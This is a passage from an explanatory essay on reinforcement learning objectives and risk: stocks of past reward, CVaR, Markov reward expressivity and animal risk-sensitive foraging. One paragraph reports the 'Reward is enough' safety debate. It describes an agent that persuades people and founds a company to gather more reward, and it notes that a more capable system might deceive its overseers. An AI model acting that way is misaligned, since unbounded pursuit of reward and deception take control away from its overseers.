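This separation helps answer questions that the usual model leaves unclear. People may save more when their income is uncertain, which economists call precautionary saving. In discounted expected utility, one function governs both their reaction to uncertainty and their willingness to move consumption between years, so it is unclear which of the two causes the saving. Backus and colleagues work through a saving problem, based on earlier work by Philippe Weil, in which the two have different parameters. In this problem, uncertainty reduces present consumption only if the agent is averse to risk, so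 risk aversion produces the precautionary saving.

The agent takes the certainty equivalent of its future utility and then adds the present. Backus and colleagues note that the reverse order, combining present and future before taking the certainty equivalent, makes preferences inconsistent over time unless it reduces to discounted expected utility. Porteus's version of exponential utility follows the consistent order, with reward in place of consumption.

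These preferences also make the agent care about when it learns things, even if it can't act on the information. Suppose it consumes 5 today, and a coin flip determines whether it gets 11 or 0 tomorrow. For the agent that dislikes only risk, the plan has a utility of 4.86 if it learns the result today and 3.88 if it learns it tomorrow. The agent that dislikes only unevenness would rather wait, since its utility is 4.48 if it learns today and 5.25 if it learns tomorrow. In general, the agent prefers early news if $\kappa < \rho$. Some people like to know early, but a designer may not want a system to give up reward for information it can't use.

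An agent with $\kappa \neq \rho$ doesn't maximise the expected value of any fixed utility function over whole histories, so no reward function, even one that depends on the entire past, can reproduce its ranking of all lotteries. The agent can still plan backwards, using the recursion above in place of the Bellman equation.

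## Recording past rewards in the state

Several objections to expected discounted reward depend on what the state leaves out. If the state includes a count of meals, for example, the designer can cap their value by giving a reward of 1 for each of the first two meals and 0 for any later one. Similarly, a can-collecting robot that has two battery levels and needs only five cans can have a state for each combination of battery level and can count, from zero to five, which makes 12 states.

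Recording past rewards in the state is the main defence of the standard model. Its supporters can argue that many supposed counterexamples can be handled by adding detail to the state, without changing the objective.

### Rewards from differences in utility

Bowling and colleagues' general method converts utilities into rewards by making each reward the change in the utility of the history. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of all the money it has received. If it receives 9 and then 7, its rewards are 3 and 1, which add up to $\sqrt{16} = 4$. The second reward is less than the $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ it would have got for receiving 7 first, because it already has 9. To compute the second reward, the agent needs to know the total it had already received, but not the individual payments that made up that total.

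The state on which the agent bases its actions must include the record of past rewards, even if the reward already depends on that record. Suppose a robot gets no reward for the sixth can it collects. If it doesn't know how many cans it has collected, the reward for each one seems to vary at random, and the robot can't learn when to stop.

With discounting, a plain total no longer works, because a reward's effect on the return depends on when it came. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott solved this problem in 2011 with a record called the stock. If $c$ is the stock before a reward $r$, the stock afterwards is

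$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ puts past rewards on the same scale as present ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a stock of 0, a reward of 2 raises the stock to 2.22, because a reward of 2 now adds as much to the return as a reward of 2.22 one step later. If the next reward is 1, the stock becomes $(2.22 + 1)/0.9 \approx 3.58$.

After $n$ steps, the stock and the remaining return satisfy

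$$c_n + G_n = \frac{c_0 + G_0}{\gamma^n}$$

The agent can therefore judge how its next actions will affect its whole return, apart from the factor $\gamma^n$. The designer can also set a target with the starting stock $c_0$. For a target return of 6, the stock starts at −6 and is 0 when the agent has exactly reached the target.

#### The variance example

The stock also solves the two-step problem in which a variance-averse agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. A variance penalty is not an expected utility, so this takes one extra step. The variance of the return is the smallest possible average squared distance from a fixed number $m$, and the best $m$ is the mean. Therefore

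$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[G] = \max_m \, \mathbb{E}\big[\,G - \lambda\,(G - m)^2\,\big]$$

For any fixed $m$, the right side is the expected value of a quadratic utility. With $\lambda = 3$ and $m = 1$, returns of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −3, 1 and −1, and the differences between these utilities give the rewards for the second choice.

| Stock after the first reward | Reward for choosing 0 | Reward for choosing 1 |
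|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

An ordinary reward maximiser chooses 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, the plan that removes all variance. The designer repeats the calculation for other values of $m$ and keeps the best result. The highest expected utility is 0.25 for $m = 0.5$, 1 for $m = 1$ and 0.75 for $m = 1.5$. No value of $m$ gives an expected utility above 1, so the best plan has a score of 1, as before.

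### CVaR as satiation at a threshold

Bäuerle and Ott developed the stock to maximise CVaR, which an earlier section defined as a maximum over a threshold $z$. Since the agent chooses its policy to maximise the same quantity, the two maximisations can take place in either order:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \Big( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[(z - G)^+\big] \Big)$$

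For a fixed threshold $z$, an agent concerned with the worst outcomes minimises the average amount by which its return $G$ falls short of $z$. This is the same as maximising the expected value of $\min(G, z)$, so the agent behaves as if it were satiated at $z$.

Consider again the coin toss in which heads gives 6 and tails leads to a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 3 or 10. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the expression in brackets has these values:

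| Threshold $z$ | Plan: sure 4 after tails | Plan: gamble after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.5 |

The best threshold is 6, which gives the plan to gamble a score of 4.5. The agent therefore starts with a stock of −6. After tails, taking the sure 4 would leave it 2 short of its target, but gambling would leave it only 1.5 short on average, so it gambles as planned.

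The agent's preferences before and after the toss still conflict. If it chose a new threshold after tails, it would choose 4 and take the sure amount. The stock preserves the original threshold and so keeps the agent to its first plan, which is one way to implement commitment.

*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that want the best chance of reaching a required return. It adds the return still needed to the state, so ordinary learning algorithms can solve the problem. Its main application is choosing a route to arrive on time. Suppose a motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes otherwise, while a back road always takes 35. A driver with 40 minutes left should take the back road, since it guarantees arriving on time. With 30 minutes left, only the motorway offers any chance. The best choice at the same junction therefore depends on the time remaining as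 well as the driver's position.

### Which objectives become solvable

Without a stock, dynamic programming can optimise only a narrow class of objectives. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues, determines how much adding a stock widens that class. Their method keeps a distribution of returns for each combination of state and stock, and chooses actions by applying the objective to the stock plus the remaining return.

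In undiscounted tasks with a limited number of steps, the method can optimise any expected utility of the return, including capped, square-root and quadratic utilities.

With discounting, the objective must also rank returns in the same way after they have all been multiplied by $\gamma$. The stock determines the whole return only up to the factor $\gamma^n$, so a preference that changes with this factor would require the agent to know how many steps have passed. For a utility function $f$, the condition is that some $\alpha$ satisfies

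$$f(\gamma x) = \alpha f(x) + (1 - \alpha) f(0)$$

for every $x$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in CVaR.) The shortfall below zero satisfies the condition with $\alpha = \gamma$, and the squared distance from zero satisfies it with $\alpha = \gamma^2$. Exponential utility does not satisfy it, because its risk aversion fades as discounting shrinks the stakes. A different record may avoid the problem. Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder (2014) stored the discounted total and the current discount weight separately, and Pires and colleagues suspect that this removes the need for the condition.

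When the condition holds, an ordinary reward can express the objective. If $f(0) = 0$, the reward for a step is

$$\tilde r = \alpha f(c') - f(c)$$

and $\alpha$ is the new discount factor. In the discounted sum, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after $n$ steps only $\alpha^n f(c_n) - f(c_0)$ is left. By the condition above, this is the utility of the starting stock plus the return so far, minus the utility of the starting stock. Without discounting, it is the same construction as Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing a bodily need.

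With this approach, designers can state what they want from the total and derive the step-by-step reward from it. This helps because choosing rewards directly is hard. Pires and colleagues cite Knox and others (2023), who examined published reward functions for autonomous driving. Even under the most risk-averse of these, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 are estimated to.

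#### Tasks without an end

For discounted tasks that may continue forever, Pires and colleagues also require the objective to be Lipschitz, which for a utility function means that its slope never exceeds some fixed limit. The shortfall meets this condition, but the squared distance does not, because its slope grows without limit.

Step-by-step planning can go wrong, for example, when an agent wants the highest probability of a positive return and can, at each step, either wait for no reward or take a reward of 1 and finish. Waiting one step doesn't lower that probability, because the agent can take the reward at the next step. The same is true at every later step, so step-by-step planning may produce a policy of waiting forever, which never earns the reward. The utility function here jumps from 0 to 1 as the return rises above zero, so a tiny difference in return can change the utility as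 much as a large one.

Pires and colleagues prove that any objective satisfying their conditions for endless discounted tasks is an expected utility. It is still unknown whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary or only sufficient, so the method might also optimise some objectives in these tasks that are neither Lipschitz nor expected utilities.

For limited tasks without discounting, the method goes beyond expected utility. Suppose a policy is acceptable exactly when it has no chance of a negative return. The method can find an acceptable policy if one exists. No reward can reproduce this ranking, even with the stock in the state, because under this ranking a one-in-a-billion chance of loss is as bad as a certain loss. So step-by-step planning can work for a goal that has no equivalent reward.

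### Asking an agent for a particular return

Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent on these principles. Its neural network takes the stock as an extra input and estimates the distribution of returns for each action. They started the stock at random values during training so that one trained agent could pursue many different targets.

They first tested the agent in four-by-four grids. In one grid, one corner gave a reward of 2 and another a reward of −1, and the agent had to bring its discounted return as close as possible to a target. For eight targets between −8 and 7, the average error over 30 training runs was at most 0.15. In another grid, each step of delay halved the weight of a reward. The agent reached targets from 1 down to 0.06 almost exactly by waiting before it collected a reward.

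Another grid tested CVaR. A safe corner gave a reward of 1. A risky corner gave 3, but to reach it the agent had to enter a neighbouring cell that gave a reward of −2 half of the time. With a small $\alpha$, the agent usually went to the safe corner, and it chose the risky one more often as $\alpha$ increased. This fits the theory, but the grid is a strange test of caution because the risky route's worst outcome is barely worse than the safe route's. Each corner is three moves from the start and $\gamma$ is 0.997, so the discounted return is 0.994 on the safe route and about 0.988 on the risky route if the agent is unlucky. A cautious agent therefore gives up an even chance of a return of nearly 3 to avoid a return that is less than 0.01 lower.

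The agent also made errors that no level of caution would justify. Sometimes it wrongly estimated that every action would reach the threshold, so all the actions seemed equally good and it chose at random. Meanwhile, each step divided its negative stock by $\gamma$, and the shortfall grew until no possible reward could make it up.

In another test, the agent had to collect a minimum amount of reward and then finish as fast as possible. With a minimum of 1, it took 11.6 steps on average, while the best policy needs no more than 8. Pires and colleagues suspected that the agent slightly overestimated its shortfall and that the objective magnified this error by giving shortfalls a weight of 50. When they raised the weight to 500, the agent became even more cautious, as this explanation predicts.

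They then used the video game Pong, in which each player scores a point by getting the ball past the other. The agent had to reach a given discounted score instead of winning by as much as possible. For six targets between −4 and 2, the average error over 12 training runs was between 0.14 and 0.29. For a target of 4, the agent reached only 2.26 on average, perhaps because it had too little experience of high scores.

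The Pong results depended on two adjustments. A point scored after a minute would have changed the discounted score by only 0.07, so the experimenters shortened episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. They also could not obtain the results without editing the agent's stored experience. The ball's movement doesn't depend on the stock, so they could recalculate a recorded sequence of play as if the agent had begun with another target.

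These experiments compare the agent's results with its targets rather than with those of other methods, so they don't show that a stock is the best way to get one network to reach many different totals.

### The cost of a larger state

The size of the record depends on the rewards. If each of 20 steps gives 0 or 1, there are 21 possible totals. If the first step gives 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4 and so on, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million. Adding the stock to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one, but that problem can be very large, so the method does not contradict the result that optimising a mean–variance objective is NP-hard.

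A neural network can generalise between stocks, since similar stocks often call for similar actions, but it still needs experience with a wide range of them. In Pong, editing stored experience provides this without more play. The method works only if the designer knows how each event would have changed a different stock, and if the stock doesn't influence what happens next. An animal's food level fails the second condition because it affects how fast the animal can run.

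Some goals, such as visiting a list of places in the right order, require the state to record more than a total. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, question whether rewards that depend on the entire history are a reasonable target for learning. The defence is most convincing when a small record is enough, such as the number of meals, cans or minutes left.

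### Preferences about what might have happened

A larger state can record everything that has happened, but some preferences, such as the parent's preference for a fair coin toss, also depend on what might have happened instead. Adding "after a fair toss" to the record would accommodate that preference, but some others are harder to include.

With CVaR, for example, the reward for a fixed threshold makes the best plan optimal but can rank other plans incorrectly. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the threshold is 6, as in the coin example. One plan guarantees 3.9, and another gives 6 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0. Their CVaRs are 3.9 and 3, so the agent should prefer the guarantee. But their expected returns, capped at 6, are 3.9 and 4.5, so an agent maximising this reward would prefer the gamble. A learner that never finds the best plan may therefore settle on the gamble instead of the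 guarantee.

No other reward can correct this in general, because CVaR violates independence. The same is true of the variance penalty and of a limit on the average number of broken parcels. For these goals, a reward on the enlarged state can make the best policy optimal but can't rank all the others correctly, so it meets only the weaker standard of expressing a goal.

Skalse and Abate identify another class of goals, which they call modal tasks, that depend on what the agent could do. For example, an agent told to "always be able to return to the start" must keep a way back open, even if it never uses it. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such tasks. A designer who knows the environment could penalise the states from which the agent can't return, but that reward might be wrong if the environment changed, for instance if a door were locked.

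### Does the defence explain too much?

Any policy that picks one action in each state is optimal for some Markov reward. So if the state contains the whole history, any deterministic behaviour is optimal for some reward. If we can choose both the state and the reward after watching a rat, then saying that it maximises expected reward doesn't rule out anything it could do.

The claim becomes more substantial if a reward has to do more than make one policy optimal. Abel and colleagues consider a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. They argue that naming the best behaviour may not fully describe her task. In a grid with a goal and a fire, for instance, Alice may want Bob to reach the goal quickly but also think that standing still is better than walking into the fire. A description of the best route doesn't include this second preference.

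They study three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of courses of events. For each, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. One such task accepts any policy that always moves in the same direction. In a grid where the state is just the agent's position, no reward can place these policies above all others.

The reason is easiest to see in the earlier example of an agent that passes through two states and should take different actions in them. Write $V_{12}$ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Each policy's value is the sum of one reward from each state, so

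$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

No reward can make both policies on the left better than both policies on the right. Recording the first action in the state solves this, because the designer can then reward the agent for taking a different action in the second state. The same fix works for moving in one direction.

Abel and colleagues also give a fast way to check whether a task has a suitable reward. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the policy leads to each situation. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality, and a standard algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. They applied this method to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sampled sets had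 no suitable reward, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside specially constructed cases, though random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks that people want done.

A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A theory that assigns rewards separately in each environment explains little. Requiring the same reward across many environments is another way to keep the theory from being empty, because it can then turn out to be wrong.

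Even when the state includes the whole history, the stronger standard requires preferences to satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This is a substantial claim, and it appears to be false for people who make the common Allais choices.

#### How finely to describe an outcome

Even those axioms rule out no preferences if a defender may describe outcomes as finely as necessary. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and yet prefers climbing to staying at home. These preferences seem to violate transitivity. But Maurice might say that staying at home is cowardly only if he has turned down a climb to do it. Staying at home after turning down a climb and staying at home after turning down Rome are then different outcomes, so his preferences do not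 form a cycle.

If every such distinction is allowed, no set of choices can violate transitivity. Broome's solution counts two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This preserves the axioms' content, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, which the axioms don't supply.

In a 1996 paper on decision theory as a theory of practical rationality, James Dreier defends a view closer to David Hume's, on which reason does not dictate what people should want. Someone who holds such a view would naturally distinguish outcomes by what the agent cares about. This avoids judging the agent's desires from outside, but unless an observer has evidence of those desires besides the choices in question, the redescription is as empty as before.

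Adding a record of past rewards to the state raises the same issue, because it makes the third meal a different event from the first. Hunger justifies this distinction for prediction because researchers can measure it before the animal chooses, unlike a record added only after an unexpected choice.

A designer has more freedom than someone modelling behaviour. If a firm wants exactly five cans, it can include a count in the state without showing that the count matters to anyone else. The firm is using the reward to specify a task, not to explain behaviour, so the reward's flexibility is no objection to it. However, the agent must be able to observe the count and learn from it.

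### Is one number enough?

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They argued that a single number per step can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods designed for multiple objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases.

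Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that methods that handle lists of rewards are more general, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They also object that adding up objectives with fixed weights excludes some sensible compromises. For example, the drone can deliver ten parcels to either of two villages or four to each. If the villages have weights $w$ and $1-w$, the even split always scores 4, while serving the village with the larger weight scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the even split the best plan.

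This is a good argument against fixed weights, but not against every single-number reward. If the state records the day's deliveries, the designer can reward each increase in the smaller of the two totals, which makes the even split the best plan. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk needs a similar qualification, because Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a Markov reward with a fixed discount factor generally cannot express risk aversion unless the state includes a record such as the stock.

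Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals need food, water, safety and company, and the relative value of these goods depends on circumstances. Activity in brain regions that seem to measure different goods on a common scale also reflects a higher value for food when the animal is hungry. This is evidence against a fixed exchange rate between goods, but a reward that depends on the state of the body can vary in the same way. The biological evidence therefore doesn't settle whether one number per step is enough.

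Their argument about changing goals is more persuasive. An agent that receives only a total can't tell how much of it came from speed and how much from safety. If its designer later decides that safety matters more, the agent may have to learn again from the beginning. An agent that receives the two numbers separately can learn about both and adapt almost at once. The Pong agent has a limited form of this flexibility, since its designer can change the target without retraining it. An agent with separate rewards would still need some rule for combining them when they conflict.

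The two sides also disagree about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and even found a company to get more. They present this as a way general intelligence might arise from a simple reward. Vamplew and colleagues consider it dangerous because nothing in the reward limits what the agent may do for another pebble. They would rather give such a system several explicit objectives, including safety, so that people can inspect the compromises it makes and correct them. They concede that a system more capable than the people overseeing it might deceive them or reason in ways they can't follow. In that case, separate objectives would make its behaviour easier to examine but wouldn't guarantee control over it.

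## Animal choice between fixed and variable rewards

Biologists study animals' attitudes to risk, meaning variability rather than danger, by letting an animal choose between two food sources that provide the same amount on average. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, describes a typical experiment, in which one source always provides three seeds and the other provides six or none with equal probability. The animal has to learn these probabilities by trying both sources. An agent whose reward is the number of seeds would be indifferent, but most animals prefer one source or the other.

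The best-known result comes from yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds that Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested in 1980. Juncos getting enough food to cover their energy needs preferred a fixed number of seeds, while those getting too little preferred a variable number. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, point out a flaw in the method. To control how fast the birds ate, the experimenters made them wait longer after a larger meal, so the variable option varied in delay as well as amount.

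Caraco and colleagues removed this flaw in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. One feeding station gave four seeds on every visit, and the other gave one or seven with equal probability. At 19°C the birds preferred the four seeds. At 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, they preferred the gamble. Kacelnik and Bateson, however, list the result in the cold as either a preference for the gamble or no preference.

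### The energy budget rule

When food is short, choosing the variable reward may be a bird's best chance of surviving. Suppose a junco can make 25 more visits before dusk and will starve overnight unless it eats a certain number of seeds by then. Over those visits, the fixed station gives exactly 100 seeds, and the variable station gives 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15.

| Seeds needed by dusk | Chance of survival, fixed station | Chance of survival, variable station |
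|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100% | 65.5% |
| 105 | 0% | 34.5% |

David Stephens published the general argument in 1981. Let $x_0$ be the bird's present energy reserves, $g$ its mean gain per hour, $\tau$ the hours left until dusk and $x_s$ the reserves it needs to survive the night. If the total gain is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(\text{survival}) = \Phi\left(\frac{x_0 + g\tau - x_s}{\sigma}\right)$$

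where $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, increases with $z$. If the bird expects to end the day above the threshold, the numerator is positive, so a smaller $\sigma$ improves its chances. If it expects to end below, the numerator is negative and a larger $\sigma$ is better. This is the energy budget rule: play safe when the expected reserves at dusk are sufficient, and gamble when they are not.

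Houston and Rosenström (2023) explain in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that the rule also holds if the bird, instead of choosing one station for the whole day, can choose again after each visit based on its current reserves and the time left.

Houston and Rosenström reject the claims, made in several papers, that risk-sensitive animals are irrational or don't maximise expected utility. A junco that follows the rule maximises the expected value of a utility function that is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. It doesn't maximise its expected food, since it would accept less food on average for a better chance of reaching the threshold.

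The standard reinforcement learning model can represent this bird with a state that includes its reserves and the time, and a reward of 1 at dusk if it has enough reserves and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected return would then switch between the stations exactly as the rule requires, like the driver in an earlier section whose best route depends on the minutes left. The juncos' behaviour is therefore evidence against treating each seed as one unit of reward, but not against maximising expected reward.

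Biologists also have a reason, independent of the bird's choices, for using this utility function. They assume that natural selection favours animals that maximise reproductive value, an animal's expected contribution to future generations. This helps answer the worry that a researcher can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour. But reproductive value is hard to measure. Mayack and Naug estimated a utility function for honeybees from the proportion that survived 6 or 24 hours without food after meals of different sizes. Houston and Rosenström object that survival is only part of reproductive value, especially in a social insect, where colony growth also matters.

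A more realistic utility function can also change the predictions. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food to survive, which is worth 5, and 14 units to reproduce as well, which brings the total to 7. Three options all have a mean of 12 units:

| Option | Possible amounts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 | 5 |
| Moderately variable | 10 or 14 | 6 |
| Highly variable | 8 or 16 | 3.5 |

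The moderately variable option is best because it offers a chance to reproduce without risking starvation. Rufous hummingbirds do prefer intermediate variability in experiments, which a simple preference for or against variance would not explain. However, adding thresholds makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers establish where the thresholds are before observing the choices.

### How well the rule predicts behaviour

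Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 papers on 28 species. Nineteen studies varied the amount of food and also manipulated the animals' energy budgets. In 14 of them, animals became at least somewhat more willing to gamble when food was short, but only eight found a complete switch from avoiding the gamble to preferring it. At least four of those eight used the method that confounds amount with delay. Kacelnik and Bateson also suspect the true failure rate is higher, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

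A later review by Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) is less favourable. According to Houston and Rosenström, it reports that only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. They caution that an experimenter who calculates an animal's energy budget in a cage may misjudge what the animal has evolved to expect in the wild.

Other experiments are consistent with the rule, at least in direction. In *Intersection of effort and risk* (Miller, Thomé and Cowen, 2013), rats preferred variable food more strongly when they had to run in a stiff wheel than when the wheel turned easily. Rats also preferred variability more when their food was low in calories.

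The clearest support among the more recent tests comes from Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*. They taught lizards that a dish of one colour always contained two mealworms and a dish of another colour contained either none or four. In the test, 24 lizards could choose twice every day, while another 22 went without food for 48 hours between test days. The lizards had 28 trials and made no choice in some of them. On average, the well-fed lizards chose the fixed dish 9.9 times and the variable dish 7.3 times. The starved lizards did the opposite, choosing the fixed dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times.

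The rule predicts this reversal, but the preferences were weak. Each group chose its preferred dish less than 60% of the time, whereas a lizard following the rule exactly would always choose the same dish while its energy budget stayed on the same side of the threshold. Banerjee and Thaker did not measure energy budgets directly, and the two groups' changes in body mass did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows that hunger affects the preference, but not that the starved lizards were below a survival threshold.

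In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011) found the opposite effect of hunger. One lever always delivered 0.01 ml of sugar solution. In the riskiest condition, the other delivered 0.08 ml with a probability of one in eight. Mice with free access to food and water pressed both levers equally often, while mice deprived of either food or water preferred the safe lever. Thirsty mice chose it almost exclusively at the start of a one-hour session, but this preference was gone after about 40 minutes of drinking.

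Leblond and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the energy budget rule, if a negative budget means deprivation and a positive one means satiety. But a hungry mouse may still expect to get enough food from the safe lever, in which case the rule predicts that it will choose that lever. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the simpler idea that hungry animals prefer risky options, but weaker evidence against the rule.

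The drive-reduction model of Keramati and Gutkin, in which an animal gains reward by moving closer to a bodily set point, also does not fit all of the results. When the drive is the squared distance from the set point, a sure four units of food brings 16 more reward on average than an even chance of eight or none, however hungry the animal is. This matches the choices of the deprived mice and the well-fed lizards, but not those of the indifferent mice or the starved lizards that gambled.

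In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025) let four rats move between two arenas where food gradually ran out. Pellets came half as often in the risky arena as in the standard one, but two at a time. When moving between arenas took 5 seconds, the rats spent less time in the risky arena than in the standard one. When it took 30 seconds, which reduced the food they could collect in a session, they spent equal time in both.

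Garcia and Wikenheiser describe this as contrary to the energy budget rule, but they also say the rule predicts more tolerance of risk when food is scarce, which is what they found. The experiment is a weak test of the rule anyway, because the rats never came to prefer the risky arena, the timing of the food varied along with its amount, and the experimenters gave the rats extra food every day to maintain their weight.

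Individual choices may test the rule better than averages do. After an unlucky visit, a bird already below its threshold is even further from it and has more reason to gamble. The rule therefore never predicts that an animal will leave the variable option after a loss. Yet rats tend to repeat a gamble after winning, and monkeys and people often return to the safe option after losing. Houston and Rosenström consider this pattern a problem for the rule and recommend that researchers report whole sequences of choices.

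### Ants, Weber's law and imprecise memories

Risk aversion could also be a by-product of how animals perceive or remember food. De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues tested this with black garden ants in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (2021). Each ant made eight training visits to sugar solutions with one of two scents. One scent always came with the same concentration, and the other came alternately with a weak and a strong solution. The ant then chose between the two scents in a Y-shaped maze without food.

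When the mean concentrations were equal, 58 of 64 ants chose the safe scent, and 48 of 64 did when the risky option's mean was almost 50% higher. The table gives concentrations in moles per litre. The shares of ants choosing the safe scent are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw counts.

| Safe option | Risky option | Mean of risky option | Geometric mean of risky option | Chose safe |
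|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 or 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 18% |

The geometric mean of two amounts is the square root of their product. It would determine the ants' choices if perceived sweetness rose with the logarithm of concentration and the ants averaged what they perceived. The third row fits this account, because the geometric means were equal and the ants had no significant preference. The fourth row fits less well, because the risky option had the higher geometric mean but the preference for it was not significant. De Agrò and colleagues suggest that very strong solutions may all taste about the same to an ant. In the last row, the ants preferred the variable option when its weaker solution was as good as the safe one,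 so they didn't avoid variability as such.

An ant colony pools the food of many workers, so one worker's bad luck has little effect on it, as with the firm with a thousand machines in the first section. The colony would do better if its workers chose by average reward alone. In an earlier experiment by Hübner and Czaczkes, whole colonies had no overall preference between a safe and a variable feeder with the same mean, so the caution of individual ants doesn't necessarily carry over to the colony.

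#### Scalar utility theory

Psychologists explain such results with Weber's law, according to which the smallest difference an animal can notice between two amounts is proportional to their size. Scalar utility theory applies this law to memory. *Framing effects and risky decisions in starlings* (Marsh and Kacelnik, 2002) contrasts the theory with explanations based on curved utility functions, because it assumes only that memory is imprecise.

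In this theory, an animal remembers each amount with an error proportional to the amount. It chooses by recalling one past outcome from each option and taking the option with the larger recalled amount. Suppose a junco's memory error has a standard deviation of 40% of the amount, as researchers have estimated for starlings. If it recalls the 1 from the variable station, the remembered 4 from the fixed station is larger about 97% of the time. If it recalls the 7, the remembered 4 is larger about 18% of the time, because the memory of the 7 is so imprecise. The junco therefore chooses the fixed station about 57% of the time.

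The same calculation gives the opposite preference for delays. If the numbers are seconds of waiting, the animal chooses the option with the shorter remembered delay, which is the variable option 57% of the time. One assumption can thus explain why animals avoid variable amounts, why they prefer variable delays, and why most preferences are partial.

Houston and Rosenström raise several objections:

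- For a gamble with two equally likely amounts, the theory always predicts risk aversion. Experiments have found the opposite in at least eight species, including pigeons, rats, gorillas, macaques and people.
- The theory can make choices too random. Pigeons in an experiment by James Mazur chose between two variable delays, one of which was longer on average. Even with an almost perfect memory, a pigeon would sometimes recall the shorter delay of the worse option together with the longer delay of the better one. The theory therefore predicts that it will choose the worse option at least a quarter of the time, but the pigeons rarely did.
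- The preference for variable delays doesn't follow in general. If the long delay is more likely than the short one, the theory can predict aversion instead.

The explanation based on logarithmic perception is also open to question. A curved relation between food and perceived food causes risk aversion only if the animal averages its perceptions. An animal that averaged the amounts themselves would not be risk-averse for this reason. Evolution favours whatever strategy leaves the most descendants on average across individuals, but an animal's brain need not calculate an average in the same way. The ants provide some evidence that their brains do calculate one, or that they behave as if their brains did.

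### Learning from a few samples

The way an animal learns can lead it to avoid a gamble, even if its reward is exactly the amount of food it receives. Suppose an animal estimates the value of each feeding station and, after each visit, moves that station's estimate halfway towards the number of seeds it received. It always visits the station with the higher estimate. Both estimates start at 4, and it tries the variable station first.

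If the animal gets 1 seed, its estimate for the variable station falls to 2.5, so it switches to the fixed station. If it gets 7, the estimate rises to 5.5 and it returns. But the estimate stays below 7, so the next time the animal gets 1 seed, the estimate falls below 4. From then on the animal always visits the fixed station and never discovers that the variable one is just as good. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then also avoids stoves that aren't hot.

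An observer would conclude that this animal was strongly risk-averse, although it does not dislike variance. Buchkremer and Reinhold (2010), in *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, found a similar result by simulating rules that collect food successfully. Houston and Rosenström note that these rules were selected for a high rate of gain and that sensitivity to variance emerged as a side effect.

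Experimenters can prevent the hot stove effect by making the animal sample both options, as De Agrò and colleagues did with the ants, but this doesn't remove the effect of recent outcomes. An animal that gives more weight to recent visits will overvalue the variable source if a long run of empty dishes is followed by an equally long run of double portions, and undervalue it if the order is reversed. Because learning can produce either kind of preference, it is a plausible explanation for many results, but researchers can predict little from it unless they know what each animal experienced.

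### Why macaques gamble in the laboratory

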